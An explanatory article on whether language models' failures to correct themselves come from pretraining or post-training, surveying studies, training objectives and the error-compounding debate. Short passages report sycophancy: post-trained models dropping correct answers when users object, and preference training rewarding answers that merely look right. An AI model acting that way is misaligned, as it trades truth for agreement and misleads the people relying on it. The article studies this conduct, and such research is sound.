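# Whether language models' failures to correct themselves come from pretraining or from post-training

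## What self-correction is and how a language model is trained

In research on large language models, self-correction means that a model revises its own output. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, basing each token on all the text so far, including its own. Suppose a user asks how many pencils a shop sold if it shipped 17 boxes of 24 and took back 30 pencils. The model writes that 17 × 24 = 398, subtracts 30, and answers 368. The correct product is 408, which would have given 378, so the model subtracted correctly but relied on its earlier mistake.

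Language models often fail to correct such mistakes, and when a user asks them to check, they sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Some researchers attribute these failures to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of mostly finished text, and others to post-training, which is all the later training that turns the text predictor into an assistant.

The model in the example can correct its mistake at two points. It can do so during generation, by writing "Wait, 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so 408" and continuing to 378 in the same response. (Words such as "Wait" or "However", which often precede a revision, are correction markers.) Or it can finish at 368 and revise its answer in a later turn, usually after a request to check. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the first generation-time correction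 and the second post-hoc correction. Post-hoc correction is usually easier to start, because a request to check is a hint that something may need fixing.

Intrinsic self-correction is self-correction with no outside information about whether the answer is right. A calculator that returns 408, or a user who points at the product, gives the model such information. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) treats intrinsic self-correction separately because gains from external feedback do not show that a model can recognize its own mistakes. Outside information can also go unnoticed. Kamoi and colleagues fault an earlier method, RCI prompting, because it used the reference answers to leave correct responses alone, and so could never make a correct response wrong. They also do not count self-consistency as self-correction, because it samples several answers and takes the majority without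 revising any of them.

Experimenters often insert a mistake into a model's text instead of waiting for the model to make one. The model assigned its own errors enough probability to generate them, but it may not have done so for an injected error, and this difference may matter.

### The four steps of a correction

To get from 368 to 378, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the wrong product, decide to revise it, and repair it. Success at one step is poor evidence of success at another. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the harder problems from a set of grade-school word problems and collected their wrong solutions. Li then asked each model whether its solution was correct and, in a separate prompt, to verify and fix it. GPT-3.5-Turbo recognized 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong but repaired only 45. Claude 3 Haiku recognized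 only 15 of its 148 but repaired 43, so a model can evidently repair errors it has not detected, probably by solving the problem again from scratch.

These models are old. Li computed the detection figures only on wrong solutions, so a model that labeled every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

Locating the error is a separate difficulty. When Li gave each model its own guess at where the error was, repairs fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 43 to 19 for Claude 3 Haiku. (According to the paper's abstract, the hints hurt all three models, but in its own counts, DeepSeek-Chat's repairs rose from 5 to 8 out of 30.) *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), drawing on 2024 experiments by Tyen and colleagues, treats location as the limiting factor, because models can repair an error once they are given its true location but cannot reliably find it themselves. The two results are consistent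 if a wrong location hurts repair more than having no location.

Li's scheme has no separate step for the decision to revise. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) suggests why one would be useful. The study trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict when the model was making an arithmetic error. The best probe flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct steps. The experimenters then re-prompted the model about the flagged steps, using five different wordings. No wording fixed more than 11.8% of the real errors, and four of the five left all 22 correct steps intact. Most of the errors remained even though the model's own activations contained a usable sign of them and the experimenters had picked out the steps. These figures don't show whether the model declined to revise or tried and failed. The decision step also covers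 the opposite fault, revising when nothing is wrong.

### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. At every position in a document the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, derives the objective from a nine-word sentence and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The probability of the sentence is the product of nine conditional probabilities. For a model that guessed uniformly it would be about 2.84 × 10⁻⁴¹, which is awkward to compute with. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into a loss to minimize:

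$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the length of the text, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns. Suppose a document contains "17 × 24 = 408", and treat 408 as one token. If the model gives 408 a probability of one half, that position adds 0.69 to the loss. If the probability is one in a hundred, it adds 4.6. If the document had contained the wrong answer 398 instead, training with the same formula would have raised the probability of 398.

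A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" continues with a question about the capital of Germany.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example conversations or worked solutions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the log-probability of an example as $\log \Pr(x) + \log \Pr(y \mid x)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and sets the first term to zero so that the model learns to produce responses and not users' questions. When a conversation has several turns, developers must also choose which assistant turns to train on. Lambert describes two common choices, which are to use only the final assistant turn or to use all of them. Suppose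 the assistant in a training conversation wrongly answers 368, the user asks it to check, and it corrects the answer to 378. Both choices train the model to write the correction, but using every assistant turn also trains it to write 368.

Preference training works from comparisons. The model's developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they first fit a reward model, which gives each response a score $r$ such that the probability of preferring response $i$ to response $j$ is $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then adjust the language model to maximize

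$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model at the start of this stage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Lambert stresses that both methods compare whole responses and also supply examples of what to avoid, whereas SFT pushes the model token by token toward one given text. The score is only a proxy for quality, since a rater may prefer the pencil answer for how it looks without having multiplied 17 by 24.

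In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, an automatic test judges each response. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) states the usual objective as maximizing $\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(o, a)\,]$, where $o$ is the model's own response, $a$ is the reference answer, and $r$ is the reward a verifier assigns. If the reference answer is 378, a response that ends in 378 gets the reward whether it was right throughout or wrote 398 and then fixed it, while a response that ends in 368 gets nothing even if its subtraction was sound.

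Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) for a whole family of models from the Allen Institute for AI in *Olmo 3*. The table tracks the 7-billion-parameter version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | Training data | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely crawled text and academic PDFs | Next token |
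| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and question answering, with some instruction data and thinking traces | Next token |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens, including long scientific documents | Next token |
| SFT | About 2.27 million examples, with reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Next token |
| Preference training (DPO) | 200,000 pairs: a response from a 32-billion-parameter model over one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model | Chosen over rejected |
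| Reinforcement learning | Roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and chat | Reward from automatic checks and, for some tasks, a model as judge |

In most of those preference pairs, nobody compared the two responses; the developers assumed the larger model's was better. "Preference" therefore describes the format of the data more than anyone's opinion. A detail of the reinforcement learning stage also matters for revision. The algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards, so Ettinger and colleagues discard any group in which every response earned the same reward. If the model gets the pencil problem wrong in every sample, training on that problem does nothing to fix the product, because the model must produce a correct answer at least once before training can make correct answers more frequent.

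### Objective and stage are different candidates

Four of the six rows in the table have the same objective. Patel writes that supervised fine-tuning "is no different from pre-training" except in the size and quality of the data. Lambert also lists the same loss function for both, with different data and masking.

This complicates the dispute, because "next-token prediction" names an objective and "post-training" names a stage. If SFT on polished solutions with no false starts taught a model never to recheck its work, the cause would lie in both post-training and next-token prediction, and both sides could cite the result as evidence. A claim about the origin of these failures therefore has to specify the objective, the data and the stage.

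The training stages are not cleanly separated either. A modern base model may already have been trained on assistant-style text. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces in midtraining. They also trained the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or preference training first. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* introduces rewards into pretraining.

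### What "originates in" can mean

Saying that a failure to self-correct comes from a training stage can mean that the model never learned the ability during that stage. If no training text included a correction of a wrong answer to a multiplication problem, a base model might not have learned to make one, and then no prompt would elicit it.

A failure to self-correct can also mean that the model learned the ability but does not use it. In that case, a different prompt or a little more training should reveal it. Lambert describes a more general version of this idea, the elicitation view, in which post-training mostly draws out behaviors the base model already has. He thinks this view increasingly holds only for light post-training. DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning took about 147,000 GPU hours, some 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model, and that share has grown since.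 *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (2024) says the pretraining corpus is probably the deepest source of self-correction, but that it is still unknown what in the corpus supplies it.

A later stage of training may instead have added a tendency that works against an ability the model still has. For example, a model might be able to recompute 17 × 24 but have learned to give confident or agreeable answers because those scored better in training. An earlier checkpoint that corrects itself better than a later one would be a sign of this.

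Each possibility calls for a different remedy (new training data, better elicitation, or removal of the interfering pressure), and more than one can be true at once. For example, a model might be poor at detecting its errors from the start but only later become poor at deciding when to revise.

### How experiments tell them apart

The easiest test is to give a model the same task before and after a training stage. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 open checkpoints from five lineages. It found that capitulation, dropping a stated answer because the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one, which suggests that post-training adds the tendency.

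Each training stage, though, starts from the checkpoint the previous stage produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) notes that, for value preferences, a single sequence of stages cannot separate what a stage does from what it inherited. It therefore trained models along five paths, including SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) similarly compares the branches of the Olmo 3 family. It also runs the reasoning models with their thinking suppressed, which helps to separate the effect of the changed weights from the effect of writing out a long chain of reasoning.

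A stronger test changes the training data and keeps everything else fixed. This is expensive at full scale, and ordinary pretraining corpora are too opaque for it, so *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) built a fully controlled setting to isolate the causal effect of each training stage. Measuring existing data is easier but gives weaker evidence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored training examples from three model families for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of truth, and found that the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This shows what the models were trained on, but not which part of that data changed them.

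The remaining test changes the training objective. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) takes a checkpoint from partway through pretraining and trains one copy by reinforcement learning, another by SFT on reference solutions, and a third by SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the same questions, each until it stops improving. All three copies start from the same checkpoint, so a difference between them cannot come from pretraining. But it may not come from the objective alone, because the SFT copy trains on correct solutions written by others, while the reinforcement learning copy trains on its own text, including its mistakes. This uncontrolled difference is a problem for studying self-correction, since a model may learn to correct itself by practicing on its own mistakes.

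## How self-correction fails

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported one of the most cited results on self-correction, a negative one, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They used three prompts in a row, asking each model to answer a question, then review its answer and write feedback, then answer again with the feedback in view. They allowed up to two rounds of this on GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

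They first used the correct answers as labels to stop the loop once an answer was right, as RCI prompting and a similar method, Reflexion, had done. They then removed the labels, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Revision with labels | One round without labels | Two rounds without labels |
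|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Some of the gain from using labels to decide when to retry requires no skill at correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. If a model retries only when its answer is wrong, it could guess among the other four, and two different guesses would include the right answer half the time. Guessing this way would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with labels.

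When models try to correct themselves without labels, the drop in accuracy varies a lot. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 of the GSM8K questions, so its four-point drop in the first round amounts to eight questions. GPT-3.5 was tested on all 1,319 and lost about one point, but its accuracy on CommonSenseQA roughly halved. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues think the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it toward another option.

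Huang and colleagues also criticized earlier work for using weak first prompts. Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly critiques and rewrites its own output, had raised scores from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task that asks for text containing a given set of words. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, first answers scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. They also objected to the amount of computation used by multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticize each other's answers. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a plain majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

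### Finding an error and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked which part of self-correction fails. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically and multistep arithmetic, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. Models then had to name the step with the first mistake or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with an accuracy of 52.87%. The mistakes were not obscure, since human annotators with no special expertise agreed with each other almost perfectly on the four tasks they marked.

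The repair test gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake in its own solution. The procedure cut the solution off just before the wrong step, sampled up to eight replacements until one differed from the original step, and let the model continue from there. The share of wrong answers this fixed ranged from 18%, on arithmetic and a bracket-matching task, to 44%, on tracking objects as they change places. Restarting from a random step fixed between 5% and 22%.

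Giving a model the true location of an error helps considerably, unlike most of the location hints in Li's experiment, which the models had to supply themselves. Finding errors is one bottleneck, but Tyen and colleagues' conclusion that models' correction abilities are robust seems generous, since in all five tasks most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even after the model was told where to start again.

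Looking harder for errors can also make models less accurate on correct solutions. When Tyen and colleagues had models check each step separately, accuracy on these solutions fell considerably. They suggest that every extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed work published up to May 2024 and found that self-correction succeeded with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or after fine-tuning on large sets of feedback, often more than 100,000 examples. They found no convincing success from prompting alone on general tasks once they excluded studies that used answer labels or weak first prompts. The exceptions were tasks in which checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

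The fine-tuning result is relevant to the dispute about where these failures come from, because if more training can teach a model to correct itself, the failures are not inherent to language models.

### When a second pass raises accuracy

Whether a second pass helps overall depends on four quantities. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $f$ the share of right answers that revision spoils, $d$ the share of wrong answers that the model detects, and $r$ the share of detected errors that it repairs. Accuracy after revision is then

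$$a_{\text{new}} = a - a f + (1-a)\,d\,r$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, so $a = 0.8$. With $f = 0.1$, it changes 8 of the 80 right answers to wrong ones. With $d = 0.5$, it detects 10 of its 20 errors, and with $r = 0.4$, it repairs 4 of those, so it ends with 76 right answers. Its score falls even though it repairs a fifth of its errors and spoils only a tenth of its right answers, because it starts with four times as many right answers as errors. To break even, it could spoil only 4 of the 80, which is $f = 0.05$.

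Tyen and colleagues found that, on the object-tracking task, their procedure made 6.7% of right answers wrong and corrected 43.9% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, and one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

In practice, $d$ and $r$ are hard to separate because models also repair errors they have not detected. Li's counts for Claude 3 Haiku would make $r$ almost 3, but a share cannot exceed 1. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring the product $d\,r$ as a single recovery rate.

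The next table applies the formula to recent results. The counts for GSM8K and for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, come from Zhang. The counts for SAT (finding values that make a logical formula true) and for multiple-choice questions from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) come from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | First accuracy | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even spoilage | Accuracy after revision |
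|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 19.1 | 35.0 | over 100 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 5.4 | 35.0 | 4.2 | 88.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 1.4 | 20.7 | 3.4 | 87.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5 | 2.5 | 27.3 | 2.2 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6 | 6.1 | 49.7 | 94 | 65.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0 | 77.3 | 12.4 | 100 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2 | 27.3 | 16.0 | 31 | 35.4 |

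The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose 25.5 points while the larger one's fell by about one. The smaller model started with only 230 right answers and corrected 381 wrong ones, so its accuracy would have risen even if it had lost every right answer. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

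### Why recent results disagree

Recent studies are more favorable to self-correction than the 2023 ones, though not uniformly. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, two sets of hard questions and three word games, with no outside feedback. Averaged over the models, revision improved results on every benchmark. It helped most on SAT, removing an average of about 66% of first-pass errors. SAT solutions are easy to check because the model only has to put the values into the formula.

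The same pattern appeared within BBEH, one of the sets of hard questions. The study had two other models rate how easily answers to each type of question could be checked, and the ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from revision. This fits the exception Kamoi and colleagues made for tasks whose answers are easy to check.

On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three quarters of its few right answers to wrong ones, yet its score rose by 2.5 points, which was not a statistically significant gain. Its second answer was right 23% of the time when the first had been right and 12% of the time when the first had been wrong. The second answer therefore depended only weakly on the first, and revising was not far from making a fresh attempt. The study found that two passes beat one, but it did not test whether revision beats other uses of the same computation, such as a majority vote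 over several answers.

Procedures called "self-correction" can have very different effects. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Among the methods without outside tools, Self-Refine raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to 91.7%, RCI prompting raised it by half a percentage point, and a version of Reflexion without its usual tools lowered it by almost 19 points.

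The most striking gain that Tie and colleagues report is also the most doubtful. Self-Refine raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A starting score below that suggests that the first prompt, or the way the scoring read the answers, lowered the models' results. On GSM8K, a single pass with an instruction to reason step by step scored 92.0%, slightly more than Self-Refine. Tie and colleagues also found little benefit for DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, and they attribute this to the correction already built into its first pass.

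Zhang tested the most models, 29 of them with downloadable weights. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Zhang also held the first answers of 11 models fixed on BoolQ and tried five instructions to revise. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral one lowered it least, and the more forceful ones made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Huang and colleagues had similarly found that Llama-2's first-round accuracy on GSM8K varied with the feedback prompt, from 43.5% under one to 58.0% under another.

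So $f$ depends partly on the request. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that on simple factual questions, a request to reconsider makes models waver and biases them toward the prompt. Repeating the question and fine-tuning on a few examples each reduced the problem. Since so little training helped, the cause is probably not a missing ability.

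Some of the disagreement comes from scoring rather than reasoning. A scoring program extracts the answer from the model's text, so if a model works out the pencil problem correctly but runs out of space before writing 378, the program marks it wrong. If the second pass then prints 378, the score rises as if the model had corrected an error. If only the second pass is cut off, the score falls as if the model had abandoned a correct answer.

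Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these format effects from real changes in answers, mostly in small models. They looked at 12 combinations of model and task in which a meaningful share of answers was unreadable, and found that the format effects were larger than the real changes. Fixing prompts that tended to cut responses short could turn an apparent loss from revision into an apparent gain.

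As a further check, Chen and colleagues took reasoning the models had already written and made them give a readable answer based on it. Across 14 combinations, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and its effect among readable answers. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, really did change their answers, often for the worse. Chen and colleagues found almost no real change in models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, or in two much larger models, though they had less evidence for those two.

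That finding casts doubt on both reported gains and reported stability. In Zhang's data, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B's first score of 17.4% is low for a model of its kind on grade-school problems, so part of its large gain may come from format or prompting. Zhang also reports that OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision. In that run the model had to issue a verdict of "keep" or "change", and the rule kept the first answer in all 1,301 cases where it applied, 432 of them by default. The unchanged score therefore reflects how the rule works and is little evidence of the model's judgment.

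### Hard leftovers and shared mistakes

Part of the failure may not come from any particular training stage. One reason is a selection effect, since the errors left after a first attempt are mostly on hard problems.

Suppose a model solves each of 70 easy problems on 95% of attempts and each of 30 hard problems on 20%. On average, its first attempt solves 72.5 of the 100 problems, and 24 of the 27.5 errors are on hard ones. A fresh attempt at the 27.5 failed problems would solve only about 8 of them, or 30%, even though the model solves 72.5% of problems overall. We should therefore expect a low repair rate however the model was trained.

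Li found that DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest of three models, got 94% of its first answers right but corrected only a sixth of its errors. The two weaker models each corrected more than a quarter of theirs. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make more arithmetic slips, which are easier to fix.

The single-pass figures are insufficient evidence because DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors. The difference between the models is clearer over three rounds of checking, in which DeepSeek-Chat repaired 20% of its errors, GPT-3.5-Turbo 68% and Claude 3 Haiku 61%. But the three models also had different training, and Li relied on each model to classify its own errors, so the reason for the difference remains uncertain.

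The other reason is that a model checks its work with the same weights it used to do the work. If it has learned that 17 × 24 is 398, it may well get 398 again when it recomputes the product, and the check will confirm the mistake.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's checking adds to its answering. They sampled 128 responses to each question from a generator $G$, had a verifier $V$ judge each response, and kept those that $V$ rated highly. The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement in accuracy:

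$$\text{gap}(G, V) = J(G_V) - J(G)$$

Here $J(G)$ is the accuracy of all the responses, and $J(G_V)$ is the accuracy of those that $V$ kept. When the same model generates and checks the responses, a gap of zero means that its checking does not improve accuracy.

On trivia questions, models gained almost nothing from filtering their answers by their own judgments. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of the questions correctly without filtering, and filtering improved this by less than one percentage point. This is what we would expect if the errors came from missing knowledge, because a model that never learned a fact cannot use it to check an answer.

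In mathematics, by contrast, medium and large models had positive gaps when they reasoned before scoring, which means their checks contained information that their answers had not used. All the models in the main experiments were base models, so this information was available before any post-training.

On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model had a gap of 17 points over a first accuracy of 8.8%, but the three smaller models in the family had gaps of about zero. The near-zero gaps are odd because a finished sudoku is easy to check. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining had exposed most models to checks of mathematics but not of sudoku, and that the smaller models could not reason well enough to make up for that lack. If so, some failures to detect errors come from what the pretraining text contained.

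Song and colleagues also paired different generators and verifiers. When the verifier stayed the same, a stronger generator meant a smaller gap, which supports the idea that the remaining errors are harder to detect. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights, because the pairings varied the size of the models and so their ability. Isolating it would take two equally capable verifiers, only one of which was the same model as the generator. The task is also easier than self-correction in one respect, because the verifier only has to pick good responses out of 128, which often include the right answer, and doesn't have to repair any.

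Not knowing the answer can't fully explain why models are poor at detecting errors. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the errors in students' incorrect solutions even when given a correct solution.

Neither explanation accounts for right answers becoming wrong more often than wrong answers become right. A checker that shared all the solver's beliefs would approve every answer, right or wrong, so accuracy would not change. The difficulty of the problems left unsolved would not lower accuracy either. In the example with 70 easy and 30 hard problems, a fresh attempt at all of them would correct about 8 wrong answers and turn about 8 right ones wrong. In general, the expected gains and losses are equal because two independent attempts under the same conditions have the same expected accuracy.

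Shared mistakes could roughly account for GPT-3.5's loss of about one point on GSM8K, but not for its drop from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA or the drop from 80.8% to 72.3% that Zhang records for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ. In those two cases, something about the request to check, or about having the first answer in context, made the second answer worse than a fresh attempt would have been. An explanation also has to cover how models came to respond this way, and why they give in to users who object without giving a reason. In the blind spot, a model corrects an error in a user's message but not the same error in its own. The same weights process both messages, so shared mistakes don't explain this failure either.

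## The case that next-token prediction is the cause

Several arguments trace these failures to next-token prediction. People often confuse them because "next-token prediction" can mean either how a model is trained or how it generates text. A fault in one may not be a fault in the other.

### Compounding error

The best-known argument is Yann LeCun's. LeCun, a prominent machine-learning researcher, set it out in social media posts that a Japanese-language page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces. He defines $e$ as the probability that a generated token leaves the "tree" of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

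$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

At an error rate of 1% per token, a 200-token answer would be correct with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13. LeCun adds that training can reduce the error rate $e$ but cannot remove the problem. He proposes giving up autoregressive models, which produce each token from the tokens before it. Brown University (2026) reports that he still sees language models as essentially a dead end, though there he argued that they ignore images, video and other kinds of data.

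PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide on which LeCun qualified the formula with "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun has since granted that this is a strong assumption. But the formula can hold without full independence. The next token only has to go wrong with probability $e$ whenever everything before it is right, whatever happens after the first error. The formula depends much more on the premise that a model can never undo an error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, makes this premise explicit by calling $e$ the probability of an unrecoverable error. Miranda accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes the systems people run, especially those in which a verifier guides generation.

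Suppose instead that a model that has gone off track gets back on track with probability $r$ at each later token. The probability that it is on track after $n$ tokens becomes

$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

Setting $r = 0$ gives LeCun's formula again. The table keeps $e$ at 0.01 and varies $r$.

| Chance of recovery per token | On track after 200 tokens | On track after 2,000 tokens |
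|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | almost 0% |
| 0.001 | 19% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 95% |

With $r = 0.2$, the chance that 200 tokens contain no error is still only 13%. The model would go off track about twice, but for only about five tokens each time. In the pencil problem, the result depends only on whether the model is on track when it writes its final answer.

LeCun's formula therefore describes a model that cannot correct itself, but it doesn't show that language models cannot, which is the point in dispute. His definition of $e$ doesn't show this either. If the tree of correct answers includes a response that contains 398 and later corrects it to 378, then writing 398 does not leave the tree. $e$ then counts only the errors that the model will never fix, and it could be far smaller than the rate of ordinary mistakes.

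An online post, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, and the discussion below it contain a blunt version of this objection. When a model reasons in writing, it can state a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. One defender of LeCun replied with a different claim, that a model's text drifts away from human text. Let $p$ be the distribution of human text and $q$ the model's. A typical passage of $n$ tokens from the model is then less probable under $p$ than a typical human passage, by a factor of about $e^{-n\tau}$ (here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms), with

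$$\tau = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) + H(q) - H(p)$$

where $H$ is the entropy per token. The post's author answered that the probability of a long sequence shrinks like this in many settings, and that an improbable passage can still make sense. The defender also assumes that $\tau$ is positive, which it need not be. A model that always picks the likeliest token can write text that is more probable than typical human text, as well as duller.

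Compounding error also doesn't show whether the failures come from pretraining or post-training, since base models and post-trained models both generate one token at a time. LeCun doubts that either stage could solve the problem. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann LeCun*), he said that fine-tuning might cover 80% of the questions people ask, but the remaining prompts are too numerous for any training to cover.

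### Exposure bias

During pretraining, a model predicts each next token of a text that someone else wrote, but when it generates, it continues text that it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If a training document reads "17 × 24 = 408", the model may give 398 a high probability. The loss will penalize that, but the model's next prediction still starts from the document's 408, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own 398. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the possible result as a cascade of errors.

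In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that critics have confused two faults. The first arises during generation, when a model that has learned to predict very well may still drift as it runs on its own output. A procedure that checks each step and backtracks could still get the right answer from such a model. The second is that training can fail to produce a good predictor in the first place, which no amount of checking afterward would fix.

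They also give the best defense of next-token prediction. By the chain rule of probability, a product of next-token probabilities can express any distribution over texts, even one in which the writer catches every mistake. A next-token predictor can therefore represent perfect self-correction, though training may not find such a predictor.

To show that it may not, Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small route-finding task. Several paths lead out from a central starting point, like the arms of a star. The model is given a shuffled list of all the links, along with the start and the goal, and must write out the path between them. The path is easy to find by working backward from the goal, because only one link leads into each point after the start. Working forward, the model must look ahead to pick the right arm at the first step. Each later step only requires looking up the one link that leads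 onward.

The model fails because it sees the correct earlier points during training, so it can learn every later step by simple lookup. It has to learn how to find the route from the first step alone, which turns out to be too little. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, wrote the whole path correctly after training on 200,000 graphs with short paths.

| Number of paths | Guessing | Standard training | Path written backward | Answer hidden during training |
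|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |

With standard training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random and following it to the end. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the right first step, a smaller model followed even very long paths almost perfectly, so the failure was not due to compounding error. For the last column, they replaced the visible part of the answer with blanks, so the model had to work out every point from the graph alone. This worked for GPT-2 Large on these graphs but failed on larger ones, and it mostly failed for models without pretraining.

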